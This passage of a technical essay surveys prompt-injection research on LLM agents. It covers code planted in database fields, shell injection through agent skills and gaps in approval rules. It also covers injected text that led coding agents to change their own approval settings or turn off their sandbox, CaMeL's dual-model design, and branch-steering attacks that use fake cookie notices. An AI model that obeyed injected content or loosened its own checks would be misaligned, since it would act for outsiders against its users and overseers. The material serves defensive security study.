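### Agents that write database queries

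A data agent answers questions about a company's records by writing database queries and short programs, usually in SQL and Python. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified eight weaknesses in these agents and ran 3,075 tests on six agents, four open-source and two commercial. Each could be exploited through at least five of the eight weaknesses.

Most of the eight have little to do with the third premise. They concern, for instance, false figures that the agent treats as true, or requests that use up computing time. Two of the 14 attack techniques bear on it directly. In these, the attacker plants SQL or Python in an ordinary database field, the model includes it in the next query or program it writes, and the system runs the result. Planted SQL succeeded in 0% to 48% of attempts on the open-source systems, and planted Python in 16% to 68%. Databricks' commercial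 agent resisted both techniques, but planted SQL succeeded in 24% of attempts on Google's BigQuery agent, which runs only SQL. Each figure comes from just 25 attempts, so small differences could be due to chance.

After GPT-5.2 replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 in one system, the rate at which the system ran planted Python fell from 68% to 16% of attempts, but the rate for planted SQL rose from 24% to 48%.

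The damage depended more clearly on where the code ran. That same system, DB-GPT, runs its programs in a sandbox. Of the attacks meant to take control of it, 11.3% affected the sandbox, but none reached the computer outside. In each of the other three open-source systems, between 2.7% and 9.3% of such attacks reached the host computer or network. Databases and Python interpreters are built to execute the text they receive, so the remaining protection is to limit what the executed code has permission to reach.

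### A census of agent skills

An agent skill is a package of instructions and scripts that teaches an agent a task, such as booking a trip. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched all 48,682 skills in the public registry ClawHub for mistakes by honest authors. Their software flagged 848 skills in which text from an agent might reach a command or be run as code. After reading all 848, they confirmed an exploitable path in 315. A later search of file types the software had skipped added 32 more. Two reviewers often disagreed about borderline cases, mainly over whether the agent or the skill's owner controlled a setting.

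An experiment by Li and colleagues bears on where the protection should go. They had a live agent use 200 of the flagged skills while it processed content containing an injected command. The command ran in 97 cases. In 95 of those, the agent wrote a line for the shell, such as the skill's name followed by a destination city, and the shell ran the attacker's command before it started the skill, so the skill played no part in the failure. In 56 of the 97 cases, the reviewers had found no exploitable flaw in the skill.

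A program can start another program without a shell by giving the operating system a list of arguments. Each argument then arrives exactly as written, and its punctuation has no special meaning. When the researchers repeated the 97 successful attacks both ways, 92 (94.8%) worked again with the shell and 10 (10.3%) worked with an argument list. All 10 were in skills that the reviewers had already confirmed as flawed. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is old and easy to manipulate, so the 97 successes are weak evidence about current agents. The difference between the two methods should hold for newer models, because it depends on how a shell reads text.

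### Should the sender or the receiver escape the text?

Escaping text means altering or marking its special characters so that the program receiving it reads them as data. The earlier condition for encoding and decoding a message, D(E(M)) = M, applies here with one addition. Different receivers r have different decoders, so each needs its own escaping function:

D_r(E_r(M)) = M

for every text M. One common way to escape an apostrophe for a database is to double it, but if the orchestrator did this as soon as an email arrived, the staff page would show the customer's name as "O''Brien". The orchestrator can't clean the text once and then send it anywhere.

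This supports giving the job to the receiver. Its developers know which characters and notations it treats as special and when an update changes them. A receiver that does this job well is also safe with every sender, including future ones. In EchoLeak, the filter was on the sending side and didn't account for all the notations that the display accepted. GitInject provides another example. A workflow could remove every file that an agent treats as instructions, but the agent's maker decides which files those are and adds new kinds over time.

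The case for putting the defence in the sender is that the receiver often can't tell where the outside text begins. When GitHub's template pasted a summary into a shell command, the shell received a single line in which the attacker's words looked the same as the maintainers'. The summary could be told apart from the command only before the template joined them. The skills experiment is stronger evidence for defending at the sender. Perfect code in every skill would have left most of the 97 attacks working, while one change to the program that starts the skills stopped 82 of them. It is also easier to correct one program than to persuade thousands of authors to correct theirs. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with controls on who can start a workflow. Of 881 workflows with a dangerous path, a control built into a shared action protected 335, and a check added by the workflow's author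 protected only 56.

It is better to give responsibility to the code that joins the outside text to a command, query or page, because later code can't tell the two apart. That code is usually the sender, which should escape the text immediately before handing it over, using the receiver's rules. The receiver's developers should also offer a way to pass content separately from instructions, so that the sender doesn't have to escape anything by hand.

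| Receiver | What outside text may become | How to keep it as data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shell | A command | Start the program with an argument list |
| Database | Part of a query | Use a parameterised query |
| Browser | Code, or an address to fetch | Insert it as plain text, with links and pictures turned off |
| Language model | An instruction | No complete method, so limit what the model can do |

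The last row is the hard case because a language model has no fixed set of special characters, so nobody can write an E_r that works for every text. When Deng and colleagues broke up forged conversation markers, the model still obeyed the markers.

Separation also leaves the receiver responsible for checking what a value means. The 10 skills that still failed received their arguments intact and then ran them as code themselves. Google's labelling script received a well-formed issue number and applied labels to the wrong issue.

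### The summary page

In the refund pipeline, a customer's words pass from the email through a model into a database, then into the code that builds the staff page, and then to a browser. The shop should escape the summary in the code that builds the page, where it is still a separate value. The browser can't do the escaping because it receives the summary and the shop's own code as a single page. Most modern tools for building web pages escape text automatically unless a programmer turns this off, for example to let the model use bold type and bullet points.

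If a mistake lets injected code run in a staff member's browser, that code can generally do whatever that person can do on the site. If staff can issue refunds by hand there, the code could request one, and the request would appear to the payment provider to come from an authorised employee. The limit of £80 on order 1001 would still hold only if the server applied the same two checks to manual refunds.

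Displaying the summary as plain text would also prevent a leak like EchoLeak, since the browser wouldn't fetch a picture from an address it shows as characters. As a second precaution, the shop could tell browsers to load pictures only from its own server, after confirming that no service there will fetch an outside address on request. It could also limit the possible loss by giving the summarising model only the email and the details of that order, so that an injected instruction would have no other customer's data to put into an address.

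The database should store the summary in its original form, because the text may later be used outside the web page. If somebody exports the week's cases to a spreadsheet, a summary that begins with an equals sign may run as a formula. Escaping for web pages won't prevent this, so the export code has to escape the text for the spreadsheet. Each new destination needs its own escaping, and the person who adds it may not know that the text came from a customer. A separate type for untrusted text, as Poll suggests, would help.

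The shop might also add an assistant that reads the summaries and recommends which claims to approve. Escaping the text for a browser would not protect that assistant, because the customer's words would again be part of a prompt.

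## Keeping settings, checks and code out of content's reach

The immunity argument's fourth premise is that content cannot reach the orchestrator's settings, checks or code. Anderson required a monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked and small enough to analyse. These requirements divide the premise into parts that researchers have tested on real agents.

### Who can write the settings

An outsider doesn't have to break into a server to change a setting. It is enough for a model to read the outsider's text and for something the model writes to become a setting later. Let pₙ be the settings when request n arrives, and uₙ the untrusted input in that request. If the system can adjust its own settings, then

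pₙ₊₁ = g(pₙ, uₙ)

for some function g. Whenever g depends on uₙ, an outsider who sends two emails can change the rules with one and collect the money with the other. A better refund check won't help, because it applies whatever rules it finds. The settings are safe only if g gives the same result for every uₙ. In practice, this means that no model output, and nothing copied from outside content, can write to them. ScopeGate follows this rule by letting no model supply any part of its policy.

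Some records, such as the list of past refunds, have to change with each request. Only the program that checks refunds should be able to write to that list.

Memory needs similar care. Many agents save notes for later sessions, and if a model saves an injected sentence, it may reappear among the agent's own notes with nothing to show where it came from. Notes can safely influence the wording of a reply, such as using French for a customer who prefers it. But the checks should take their facts from somewhere else, because a note that the customer's refunds need no price check is dangerous if any check reads it.

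Coding agents make this separation difficult because their job is to write files, and a project's settings are also files. GitInject's most effective attacks exploited this overlap through files that agents load as project configuration. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes CVE-2025-53773, a flaw, now fixed, through which a prompt injection could get a coding agent to change its own approval settings. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reports a similar flaw, also fixed, through which an outsider's text could get an agent to turn off the sandbox that restricted its file access.

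A common remedy is to ask the user before an agent edits a sensitive file. The code editor VS Code can do this, but Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that the feature doesn't guarantee protection against changes made by commands and other tools, and that automatic approval can bypass it. The check covers only the editing feature, so the file itself remains writable. Operating-system permissions are stronger, because if the agent's account can't write to the file, no tool running under that account can either. The shop could let the orchestrator's account read the rules file but not change it, and have developers release new rules by a separate route after a colleague has reviewed them.

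### A service that trusted its own machine

Programs on the same computer often exchange requests over a local network connection. Developers commonly let their programs accept these connections without a login, assuming that a stranger elsewhere on the internet can't make them. In June 2026, Microsoft researchers showed how an agent that browses the web undermines this assumption. They found the flaw, which they named AutoJack, in AutoGen Studio, an interface for building prototypes with Microsoft's agent framework AutoGen.

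AutoGen Studio had a control service that could start programs on the developer's computer. The service accepted requests only from that computer, but a browsing agent ran there too, so any web page the agent opened could send requests. The designers exempted the service from the main login check because they expected it to do its own checking, but nobody had written that check. The service also let requests start any program.

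Opening the page was enough for the attack to work, so the model didn't have to agree to anything harmful. The agent acted as a confused deputy, giving the page the authority that came with the agent's location. Trusting a local connection breaks Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that a system must reliably identify the source of each request, because the connection identifies only the computer that sent the request, not the person who wrote it.

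AutoGen Studio's maintainers extended the login check to the service. They also made the server store the details of which program to start, so a connection can no longer supply them. They made both changes before the feature appeared in any packaged release, so the flaw affected only people who built the software from its development version during a limited period. Microsoft concludes more generally that "localhost stops being a trust boundary" once an agent can both browse the web and reach privileged services on its own machine. It recommends requiring logins for local control services and running the browsing agent in a separate account or container.

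Released products can also lack login checks. Mascellino (2026), in *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands*, reports three flaws in another AI product. The flaws exposed data and, in two of the product's deployment modes, let attackers run commands without logging in. The shop would face AutoJack's problem if its orchestrator opened links in customers' emails, perhaps to fetch a photo of a dented kettle, on a server whose administration page trusted local connections.

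### Approval rules with gaps in their coverage

The best evidence on complete mediation comes from *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026). In September, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested 11 open-source agents that load skills, assuming that an installed skill's author was malicious and the agent's developers were honest.

Their program, TrustProbe, first read each agent's source code and listed 1,566 paths by which a skill's text might reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file. It then wrote test skills containing a unique harmless marker, ran them, and recorded whether the marker reached the operation. The researchers counted a path as a vulnerability only if the marker arrived and they confirmed a harmful effect, such as the disclosure of a planted file. Of the 104 vulnerabilities they verified, 49 let a skill run commands, 27 disclosed files, 22 changed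 files, five sent network requests and one ran code.

These tests used settings that approve actions automatically, which people often choose when they leave an agent to work alone. Eight of the agents also had approval rules that users could configure, and these eight accounted for 89 of the vulnerabilities. When the researchers repeated those 89 attacks under the strictest settings that could run without a person present, 31 still worked.

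Wang and colleagues found that in nine of the 31 cases, an approval rule applied to the action, but the code that carried it out never checked the rule. In the other 22, no rule applied. Some policies restricted only tools that change something, so an agent could read any file without approval, even though reading can disclose a secret. Of the 20 attacks that disclosed files, 14 still worked. Other policies covered a named tool but not the same operation when a different part of the agent performed it.

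Full coverage seems achievable, because three agents, OpenCode, Cline and Mistral Vibe, had no verified vulnerability left under strict settings. But the evidence for successful blocking is a little weaker than the totals suggest, because the logs show an approval rule blocking 40 of the 58 attacks that stopped working. The other 18 didn't recur in that run, perhaps because the model took a different route.

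All 11 agents let a language model choose their actions, so the study doesn't test a fixed sequence like the refund pipeline. But the gaps are in the approval rules, which are ordinary code. The agents all ran on one inexpensive model, and a more resistant model might have refused some of the attacks without closing any of the gaps.

The agents' ordinary code also made the attacks more effective. When the researchers pasted the same skills' text into a normal message, only 33 of the 104 attacks worked. An installed skill had more influence because the framework listed it, prompted the model to read it, or added it to the agent's own instructions. Three agents could exempt something from approval because it came from an installed skill, and none treated it more strictly for that reason. An outsider's package could therefore loosen the policy meant to control it, which is a failure of tamper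 resistance as well as coverage.

Asking a person to approve risky actions has the same limitation. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* calls confirmation for sensitive tools the primary defence. But The Stack reports that attackers could misuse tools that VS Code's developers had considered safe enough to run without confirmation. VS Code now asks before an agent reads or writes any file outside the project.

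Wang and colleagues recommend placing checks where all routes to an operation meet and having them examine the actual arguments. For example, a check in the code that opens files covers every tool that reads one, including tools added later. Developers can't simply remove the vulnerable paths, because ordinary skills depend on them. When the researchers ran 633 real skills without any attack, 25.1% of the test runs used at least one of these paths.

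### Carrying an approval through a chain of programs

A system may check a request several times and still perform the wrong action, because a later program changes the request or loses a fact that an earlier check relied on. Suppose the shop's refund check approves £80 to "the account that paid for order 1001", and another program looks up the account number. If that program returns an attacker's account, the payment provider receives a properly formed request from an authorised sender. A signature would show only which program produced the request, as with the signed token in Safin and colleagues' experiment.

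Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, propose a design in which the evidence for a decision travels with the request. It works as follows:

1. An authorised issuer signs a grant that states whose task it is, which tools the task may use and what limits apply.
2. A signed record gives the source of each value in the request. A value from outside content or memory may fill a protected field only with a separate credential for that exact value, field and task. The credential also sets a permitted range and an expiry time.
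3. Each program has a fixed role and a contract. The contract lists what the program may assume, what it must guarantee, which fields it must leave alone and which it may change.
4. When a program changes a protected field, it must supply evidence from an independent source. For the refund, a trusted directory would sign a statement linking order 1001 to the account number.
5. A verifier checks the whole chain and issues a single-use permit for one exact action. The last program before the payment checks the permit again, in case somebody has revoked the grant or changed the policy in the meantime.

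A short proof shows why the evidence has to travel. Let c be a check that depends on some field of a request r, and let q be an earlier program that drops that field. Then there are two requests r and r′ for which

q(r) = q(r′), but c(r) ≠ c(r′)

The requests should get different decisions but look identical by the time they reach the check, so the check must refuse both or risk approving the wrong one. The refund calls A and D had this problem because the orchestrator never received the fact that distinguished them. In a chain of programs, one program may receive the distinguishing fact and then discard it.

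Zheng and Yang tested the design with 32 kinds of fault in four settings, such as payments and office email, with 20 variations of each. None of the 2,560 attacks caused a harmful effect, and all 700 legitimate tasks finished. Another 200 tasks used outside values without the required credential, and the system referred all of them for review. The best of the incomplete designs, which checked the request early and tied the final permit to one exact action, allowed 65.6% of the attacks because it didn't check what happened in between. The full process took about seven milliseconds.

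The zero is weak evidence about real attackers, because the same two people, who run the security company ZAST.AI, designed both the faults and the defence, and the tests used simulated effects and no language model. The result does show that the program enforces the conditions they wrote down. Switching off individual conditions showed which faults each one prevents.

One of those conditions is that every route to a protected action passes through the final check. The security proof assumes this, and Zheng and Yang state that a single route around the check defeats the design. The nine cases in which an agent never consulted its own approval rules would therefore also have defeated CONTINUITY. The design also relies on the people and programs that sign grants and directory entries, so content must not be able to influence them. The design makes most sense where several teams or companies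 each run part of a chain. The shop can do without most of it by having one program look up the account, check the refund and make the payment.

### An audit of the code around the model

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reviewers can find flaws in an agent's ordinary code before attackers do. The June audit covers OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer. It examines the code that builds prompts, reads the model's replies, starts tools, loads skills, saves memory and checks permissions, which the paper calls the runtime. The runtime does an orchestrator's job, although in OpenClaw the model chooses the steps.

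OpenClaw's maintainers published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026. Zhang and colleagues recovered the faulty source code for 446 of them and sorted the flaws by five boundaries. At each boundary, untrusted data meets a powerful operation and the code should make a particular check.

| Boundary | What the code should establish | Example in the refund pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- |
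| Into a prompt or memory | Whether the text can safely sit among trusted instructions | The email enters the prompt that extracts the amount |
| Into execution | Whether a value is safe for the program that will run it | The order number enters a database query |
| Into the machine's resources | Whether the action stays within its folder, sandbox or size limit | The orchestrator saves a customer's photograph |
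| Out to the network or logs | Whether an address, log entry or error message is safe to send | An error message includes a bank account number |
| From a caller to a function | Whether this caller may use this function | Somebody requests a manual refund |

AutoJack involved the last boundary, because the control service never established who was calling. The first boundary is the hardest to secure, because no method of escaping content works for a language model.

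Zhang and colleagues used two widely available code scanners. Semgrep looks for patterns in source code, and CodeQL turns a program into a database that an analyst can query. Their standard rules don't suit agents well because they were written mainly for conventional web applications. The researchers wrote additional rules based on 229 advisories published before April, then tested them once on 217 later advisories. Recall, the share of known flaws that a scanner detects, rose from 21.7% to 66.8% for Semgrep and from 13.8% to 75.1% for CodeQL.

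Those recall figures come from a lenient test. A flaw counted as detected if the scanner flagged anything in a file that the eventual repair changed, even a different problem on a different line. The scanners also examined only those files, so they did not have to find the relevant part of a large program.

The two expanded rule sets produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings on the complete, current version of OpenClaw. One reviewer read 25 from each and judged three in each group correct, a precision of 12%. At that rate, somebody would read about eight warnings to find a correct one. A correct warning meant only that the code matched the risky pattern, not that an attacker could exploit it. The sample is small, but the skill study found an even worse ratio with an older scanner, LLMSmith, where only five of 333 reports on four agents matched verified vulnerabilities.

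Some flaws leave no pattern to search for. If a list of forbidden commands lacks an entry, the code looks like correct code, and a reviewer can find the omission only by knowing what the list should contain. With the new rules, Semgrep detected 37.5% of these flaws and CodeQL 50%. Semantic Kernel's original validator had the same weakness because its list of dangerous names was incomplete.

### Weak code or close scrutiny?

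OpenClaw's maintainers published nearly six advisories a day over those months, and about a third of the 446 in the audit were rated high or critical. This may mean the code was poor. It may also mean that researchers examined a famous program closely and its maintainers reported their mistakes openly. A project may have no advisories because nobody has reviewed it.

TrustProbe applied the same procedure to every agent, so its results help separate the two explanations. OpenClaw still had the most verified vulnerabilities, with 24, and accounted for 22 of the 31 that survived strict settings. Outside attention can't explain that result. The agents with the next most vulnerabilities, 17 and 16, were also the next most popular by GitHub stars. Popular agents may have more features, and therefore more paths to protect. But Pochi, with only about 100 stars, had 13 vulnerabilities, while Pi Coding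 Agent, with 102,000 stars, had three.

In the audit, Semgrep's expanded rules detected 65.5% of the flaws from before April and 66.8% of the later ones, so the later advisories seem to involve much the same kinds of mistake. The maintainers may have been fixing individual flaws faster than they removed the causes. Or researchers may have been working through a stock of old mistakes, in which case the advisories would eventually become rarer. We can't tell which from the publication dates, because they don't show when the faulty code was written. OpenClaw's many advisories probably reflect close scrutiny, but TrustProbe treated the agents equally, and its results suggest that OpenClaw also had more flaws to find.

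### Verifying a small checker inside a large program

By June 2026, OpenClaw's repository contained 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files. Nobody can check that much code line by line, as Saltzer and Schroeder wanted, and automatic tools struggle with it too. When Zhang and colleagues ran CodeQL's 104 standard security queries on the whole repository, with a limit of four hours per query, 21 didn't finish. These included queries that trace outside data to commands and network requests, which are the paths that matter here. The researchers caution that the result depends on their configuration and time limit.

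With faster tools, someone would still have to specify what a program should do before verifying it, and a general assistant that gains features every week has no short description of correct behaviour.

Verifying a small checker is more realistic. The security core of CONTINUITY has 1,523 lines, few enough for one person to read. Its proofs cover only the abstract design, though, and nobody has verified the Python code. Tether and Agenra go further, with computer-checked proofs of their central decisions. Such a checker can have a narrow specification even when the program around it doesn't. For example, the rule "never refund more than the purchase price" stays the same as the orchestrator gains features.

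The checker's line count is misleading, however, if the rest of the program can interfere with the checker. Zhang and colleagues point out that every part of an agent runtime has the same privileges on the user's machine, so no barrier inside the runtime stops a fault from spreading. The checker therefore has to run outside the runtime.

The refund pipeline is closer to being fully verifiable than OpenClaw is. Its fixed sequence might take a few hundred lines of code, which a careful developer could read in full. But those lines would rely on libraries to decode emails, call the model and save unfinished cases, and the flaws in LangChain and n8n were in code of that sort. The shop would be safer if it assumed that somebody will eventually take over the orchestrator, and put the refund check and the payment credentials in a separate program. An attacker who controlled the orchestrator could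 then obtain only refunds that the rules allow.

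## Steering a plan that cannot be changed

The immunity argument's fifth premise is that content cannot influence which steps run or with what values. The refund pipeline violates this premise because the email supplies the amount and the account. A defender could reply that the shop's design was careless, so the premise also needs to be tested on stricter designs, which fix the whole plan before the system reads any outside text.

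A programmer can write the shop's plan once, but a general assistant receives a different request each time, so a language model has to write its plans. That model must not read anything an outsider wrote.

### Two models kept apart

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes the dual-model pattern, which Willison first proposed in 2023. A planning model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads outside content. The planning model never sees what the quarantined model writes. It refers to that text by a placeholder name, so it can have the system display an email summary without reading it.

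Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address. The planning model writes a plan to find the notes, have the quarantined model extract the address and the document's name, then fetch the document and send it. If an outsider has hidden an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may return the outsider's address, and the assistant will send the document there. Separating the two models stops injected tool calls, as Dongol notes, but injected content can still change a value that the plan uses.

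### CaMeL's labels and policies

Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this weakness in 2025 and designed CaMeL to deal with it. CaMeL keeps the two models and adds an interpreter, which is ordinary code that runs the plan. It works like this:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes the plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python.

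2. The interpreter runs the program and makes every tool call itself.

3. When the plan needs a fact from outside text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address. It stores the answer in a variable that the planning model never sees.

4. The interpreter labels every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. A value derived from an email inherits the email's labels.

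5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that somebody wrote in advance. The function receives the tool, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

In Willison's example, the policy always allows the assistant to read the last email, but allows it to send email only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user, so Bob's document would not go to the outsider's address without the user's approval.

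CaMeL calls the labels "capabilities", but unlike Hardy's tokens, they describe values rather than grant the right to use a resource. The policy check is per-call authorization that also depends on each argument's origin.

### How CaMeL performs on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such systems on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. It includes 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 security tests. In each test, a tool returns text that contains an injection.

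The benchmark measures how many tasks an agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker's goal is achieved. Ordinary code determines all three by checking the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts, which avoids the risk that a language model acting as judge might be misled by the same injection as the agent.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in its designers' evaluation. Two other groups later tested CaMeL again. *SecureClaw* (2026) covers all of AgentDojo, while Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, used only the 16 banking tasks and ran two models with and without CaMeL's policies.

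| Test of CaMeL | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designers' evaluation, 2025 | 67% | 2 |
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies off | 66.7% and 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies on | 37.5% with both models | 0 of 588 |

Both groups that re-tested CaMeL had built competing systems, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it, so their completion rates may somewhat understate how many tasks CaMeL can complete. In all the tests, attacks almost never succeeded.

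The two attacks that succeeded in the evaluation by CaMeL's designers were unusual. In one, the user asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, which the attacker had changed. The designers consider this outside the problem they set out to solve. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and AgentDojo's text matching counted the quotation as achieving the attacker's goal.

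AgentDojo mostly tests attacks that a fixed plan prevents. Its standard attack is a message telling the agent to perform an extra task first. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 pairs of banking task and attack, and found that in 97 of them the attack needed a tool call or a file that no sensible plan for the user's task would include. A fixed plan generally stops such attacks, even with no policies. The benchmark is much less informative about attackers who don't try to change the plan but supply false answers to its queries.

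### What content still decides

Suppose the shop tells its system to refund a customer who reports damage. The plan might look like this:

```
email = read_email()
damaged = ask_quarantined_model("Does the customer report damage?", email)
if damaged:
    refund(order, account_that_paid, purchase_price)
else:
    refer_to_staff(order)
```

In this setup, which is stricter than the original pipeline, the customer reaches the shop through the private refund link. The order, account and price therefore all come from the shop's records, and the email supplies only a yes or a no.

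Let q be the user's request, P(q) the plan that the planning model writes from it, and u the untrusted content. A fixed plan guarantees that, for every u,

calls(P(q), u) ∈ Paths(P(q))

Here calls(P(q), u) is the sequence of tool calls that the system makes, and Paths(P(q)) is the set of sequences that the plan allows. The set doesn't depend on the content u, so content cannot add a step, a property called control-flow integrity. But u can determine which sequence in the set the system follows. If a plan branches on k yes-or-no questions in a row, an outsider who controls every answer can choose among as many as 2ᵏ paths, or 1,024 for ten questions. The content can also supply argument values, such as Bob's address, wherever the plan takes them from outside text.

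The guarantee weakens as the plan allows more actions. Garby and colleagues saw this when they turned off CaMeL's policies and a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model had no access to the file's contents, so it wrote a loop with a branch for every tool. Two attacks succeeded through that loop without adding a step to the plan, because the plan already contained every step they needed.

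Labels work well for argument values but less well for conditions. In the refund plan, every argument has a trusted source, so a policy that checks only arguments will allow the call even if the email manipulated the quarantined model's answer. CaMeL can also extend a condition's label to the calls inside the branch. But then a policy that requires a refund's arguments and conditions to be trusted would refuse every refund for reported damage, including legitimate ones.

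FIDES, a related system, offers a compromise for this kind of value. As Garby and colleagues describe it, a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list can pass a policy because it gives an outsider little room to act. A "yes" cannot contain a bank account number, but it is still worth £80 at the shop.

### Branch steering on a computer screen

In January 2026, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues named this attack branch steering. An attacker manipulates what the system observes so that it takes a harmful branch already in the plan. The researchers studied computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

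Computer-use plans need far more branches than AgentDojo plans because a planning model that can't see the screen has to prepare for login pages, pop-up windows and failed clicks. On AgentDojo, CaMeL's plans averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. The plans that Foerster and colleagues generated for computer use averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, and about half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used. At each branch, a quarantined model looks at the screen and another model call checks a condition, such as whether the page shows a cookie notice.

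Cookie notices were also the basis of the researchers' attack. Almost every plan for a web task includes a routine for dismissing them, so an attacker can predict that step without knowing the task. The researchers made an advertisement that resembled a cookie notice. The quarantined model classified it as one, and the agent clicked on it and arrived at the attacker's website. In a second attack, they slightly changed an advertisement's pixels, which led the model to return the wrong place to click.

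The researchers then tried two ways of checking the model's answer. The first compared it with the page's underlying code. This caught the fake notice in one ad format but missed it in another, where the attacker could change what the code reported. The second used an independent model to confirm the answer. That model had trouble blocking fake notices without also blocking legitimate clicks, and the pixel attack got past it even at a setting that raised many false alarms. The researchers demonstrated these attacks on a small scale, so the results show that steering is feasible but don't measure how often it would work on ordinary websites.

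CaMeL's policies might have stopped some of this, but the researchers left them out. A policy can refuse an email to an unknown address because the tool call includes the recipient. But a click's coordinates don't show whether it will open a picture or confirm a bank transfer, so a policy has nothing useful to check.

### When influence is the task

The obvious objection to calling this an attack is that the shop chose the rule "Refund if the customer reports damage", which has to depend on what the customer writes.

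Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, offer a way to separate proper influence from improper influence, which they call judgment integrity. Let J(q, d) be the decision that an agent reaches on request q after reading untrusted data d, and let δ be an addition to the data. The addition is irrelevant to the task if it wouldn't change the answer of somebody who reasoned correctly. Judgment integrity requires that, for every irrelevant δ,

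J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where d ⊕ δ means the data with the addition. Their example is an agent that reviews scientific papers. A sentence in a paper saying that leading experts admire it doesn't improve the research, so it shouldn't improve the review.

Qu and colleagues credit CaMeL with fully protecting the choice of tools and the flow of data, but not with protecting judgment. They argue that judgment is harder to protect because a model has to see the evidence it weighs, whereas a system can keep instructions away from a planning model. Training and filters make a model harder to sway, but no known method guarantees that the equation holds for every δ.

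Three emails about kettles show what the definition covers. In each case, the question is whether the customer reports damage.

| What the email contains | Correct answer | What steers the plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A true report that the kettle arrived cracked | Yes | The evidence, as the shop intended |
| A complaint about the colour, with a hidden instruction to answer "yes" | No | The instruction, if the model obeys it |
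| A false report that the kettle arrived cracked | Yes | A lie |

Judgment integrity rules out the refund for the wrong colour. It doesn't rule out the refund for the false damage report, because the customer did report damage and a perfect reader would say so. The shop wants to know what happened to the kettle, but its question is only about what the customer wrote. Better models can reduce the number of successful injections, but they can't tell that a kettle is undamaged by reading the customer's message more carefully.

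The distinction is also less clear in practice than in the formula. A customer who writes three angry paragraphs about a scratch may be exaggerating, or the kettle may really be badly scratched and the customer may also have had a bad week. Somebody has to decide what a correct reasoner would conclude before anyone can say that the agent reasoned incorrectly.

### Limiting what each branch can do

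The shop doesn't have to settle those questions to limit its losses. It can accept that an email may trigger the refund branch and restrict what happens there. Let L_b be the largest loss that the rules for branch b allow. Then, for every email u,

loss(u) ≤ max_b L_b

For order 1001, the worst branch pays £80 to the account that bought the kettle. That limit holds even if an injection completely controls the quarantined model, provided the code enforces the rules.

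In October, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to computer use in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. In their system, COBRA, a planning model writes the full branching plan from the user's request. A second model call, which also sees no outside content from the task, lists the websites, tools and argument values that each branch may use. While the plan runs, deterministic code intercepts the web requests and tool calls that leave the computer and checks them against the current branch's list. Permissions expire when the system moves to another branch. Checking requests avoids the problem with clicks, because a click that confirms a transfer sends a request naming the transfer.

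To test COBRA, they built STEER-Bench, a set of 101 tasks in areas such as banking, warehouse logistics and medical dosing. On the 74 attacks that every system could run, branch steering succeeded 90.5% of the time against an agent with no fixed plan and 87.8% against the fixed-plan agent from the January study. The fixed plan therefore gave almost no protection against attacks designed to exploit its branches. The January agent again ran without data policies, so its result reflects the effect of the plan alone.

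None of the 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, and it wrongly blocked four of 138 legitimate runs. When the researchers switched off the protection that each group of attacks targeted, 174 of the 199 succeeded. This shows that the constraints stopped most of the attacks, although the perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the same team designed the attacks and the defence.

On other teams' benchmarks, COBRA's protection depended heavily on how detailed its constraints were. In one test, COBRA was given only a list of the websites the agent could contact, and all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded. When it was given a description of each site's operations, it blocked all 14. In 13 cases from another benchmark, the honest and malicious tool calls were identical, and the harm happened on the server, where COBRA couldn't observe it. COBRA couldn't distinguish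 these calls for the same reason that ScopeGate couldn't distinguish a refund for a returned kettle from a refund for one the customer kept.

A model also writes the constraints, and it can get them wrong. The researchers wrote the correct constraints for 30 cases by hand and compared them with COBRA's. COBRA's constraints led to the right decisions in 28 cases. Of the other two sets, one was too strict and one permitted something the user hadn't authorized.

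Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that COBRA doesn't establish whether a branch's condition is true. If permission to act depends on a fact that only untrusted content can supply, COBRA is supposed to ask the user before settling the plan. It did so in 20 of 22 such cases. In a follow-up with 11 tasks, it completed 10 when the user supplied the missing value. When the user told it to rely on the record on file, it completed none, though it stopped safely every time. A shop that wants its system to take the customer's word would probably have the same difficulty.

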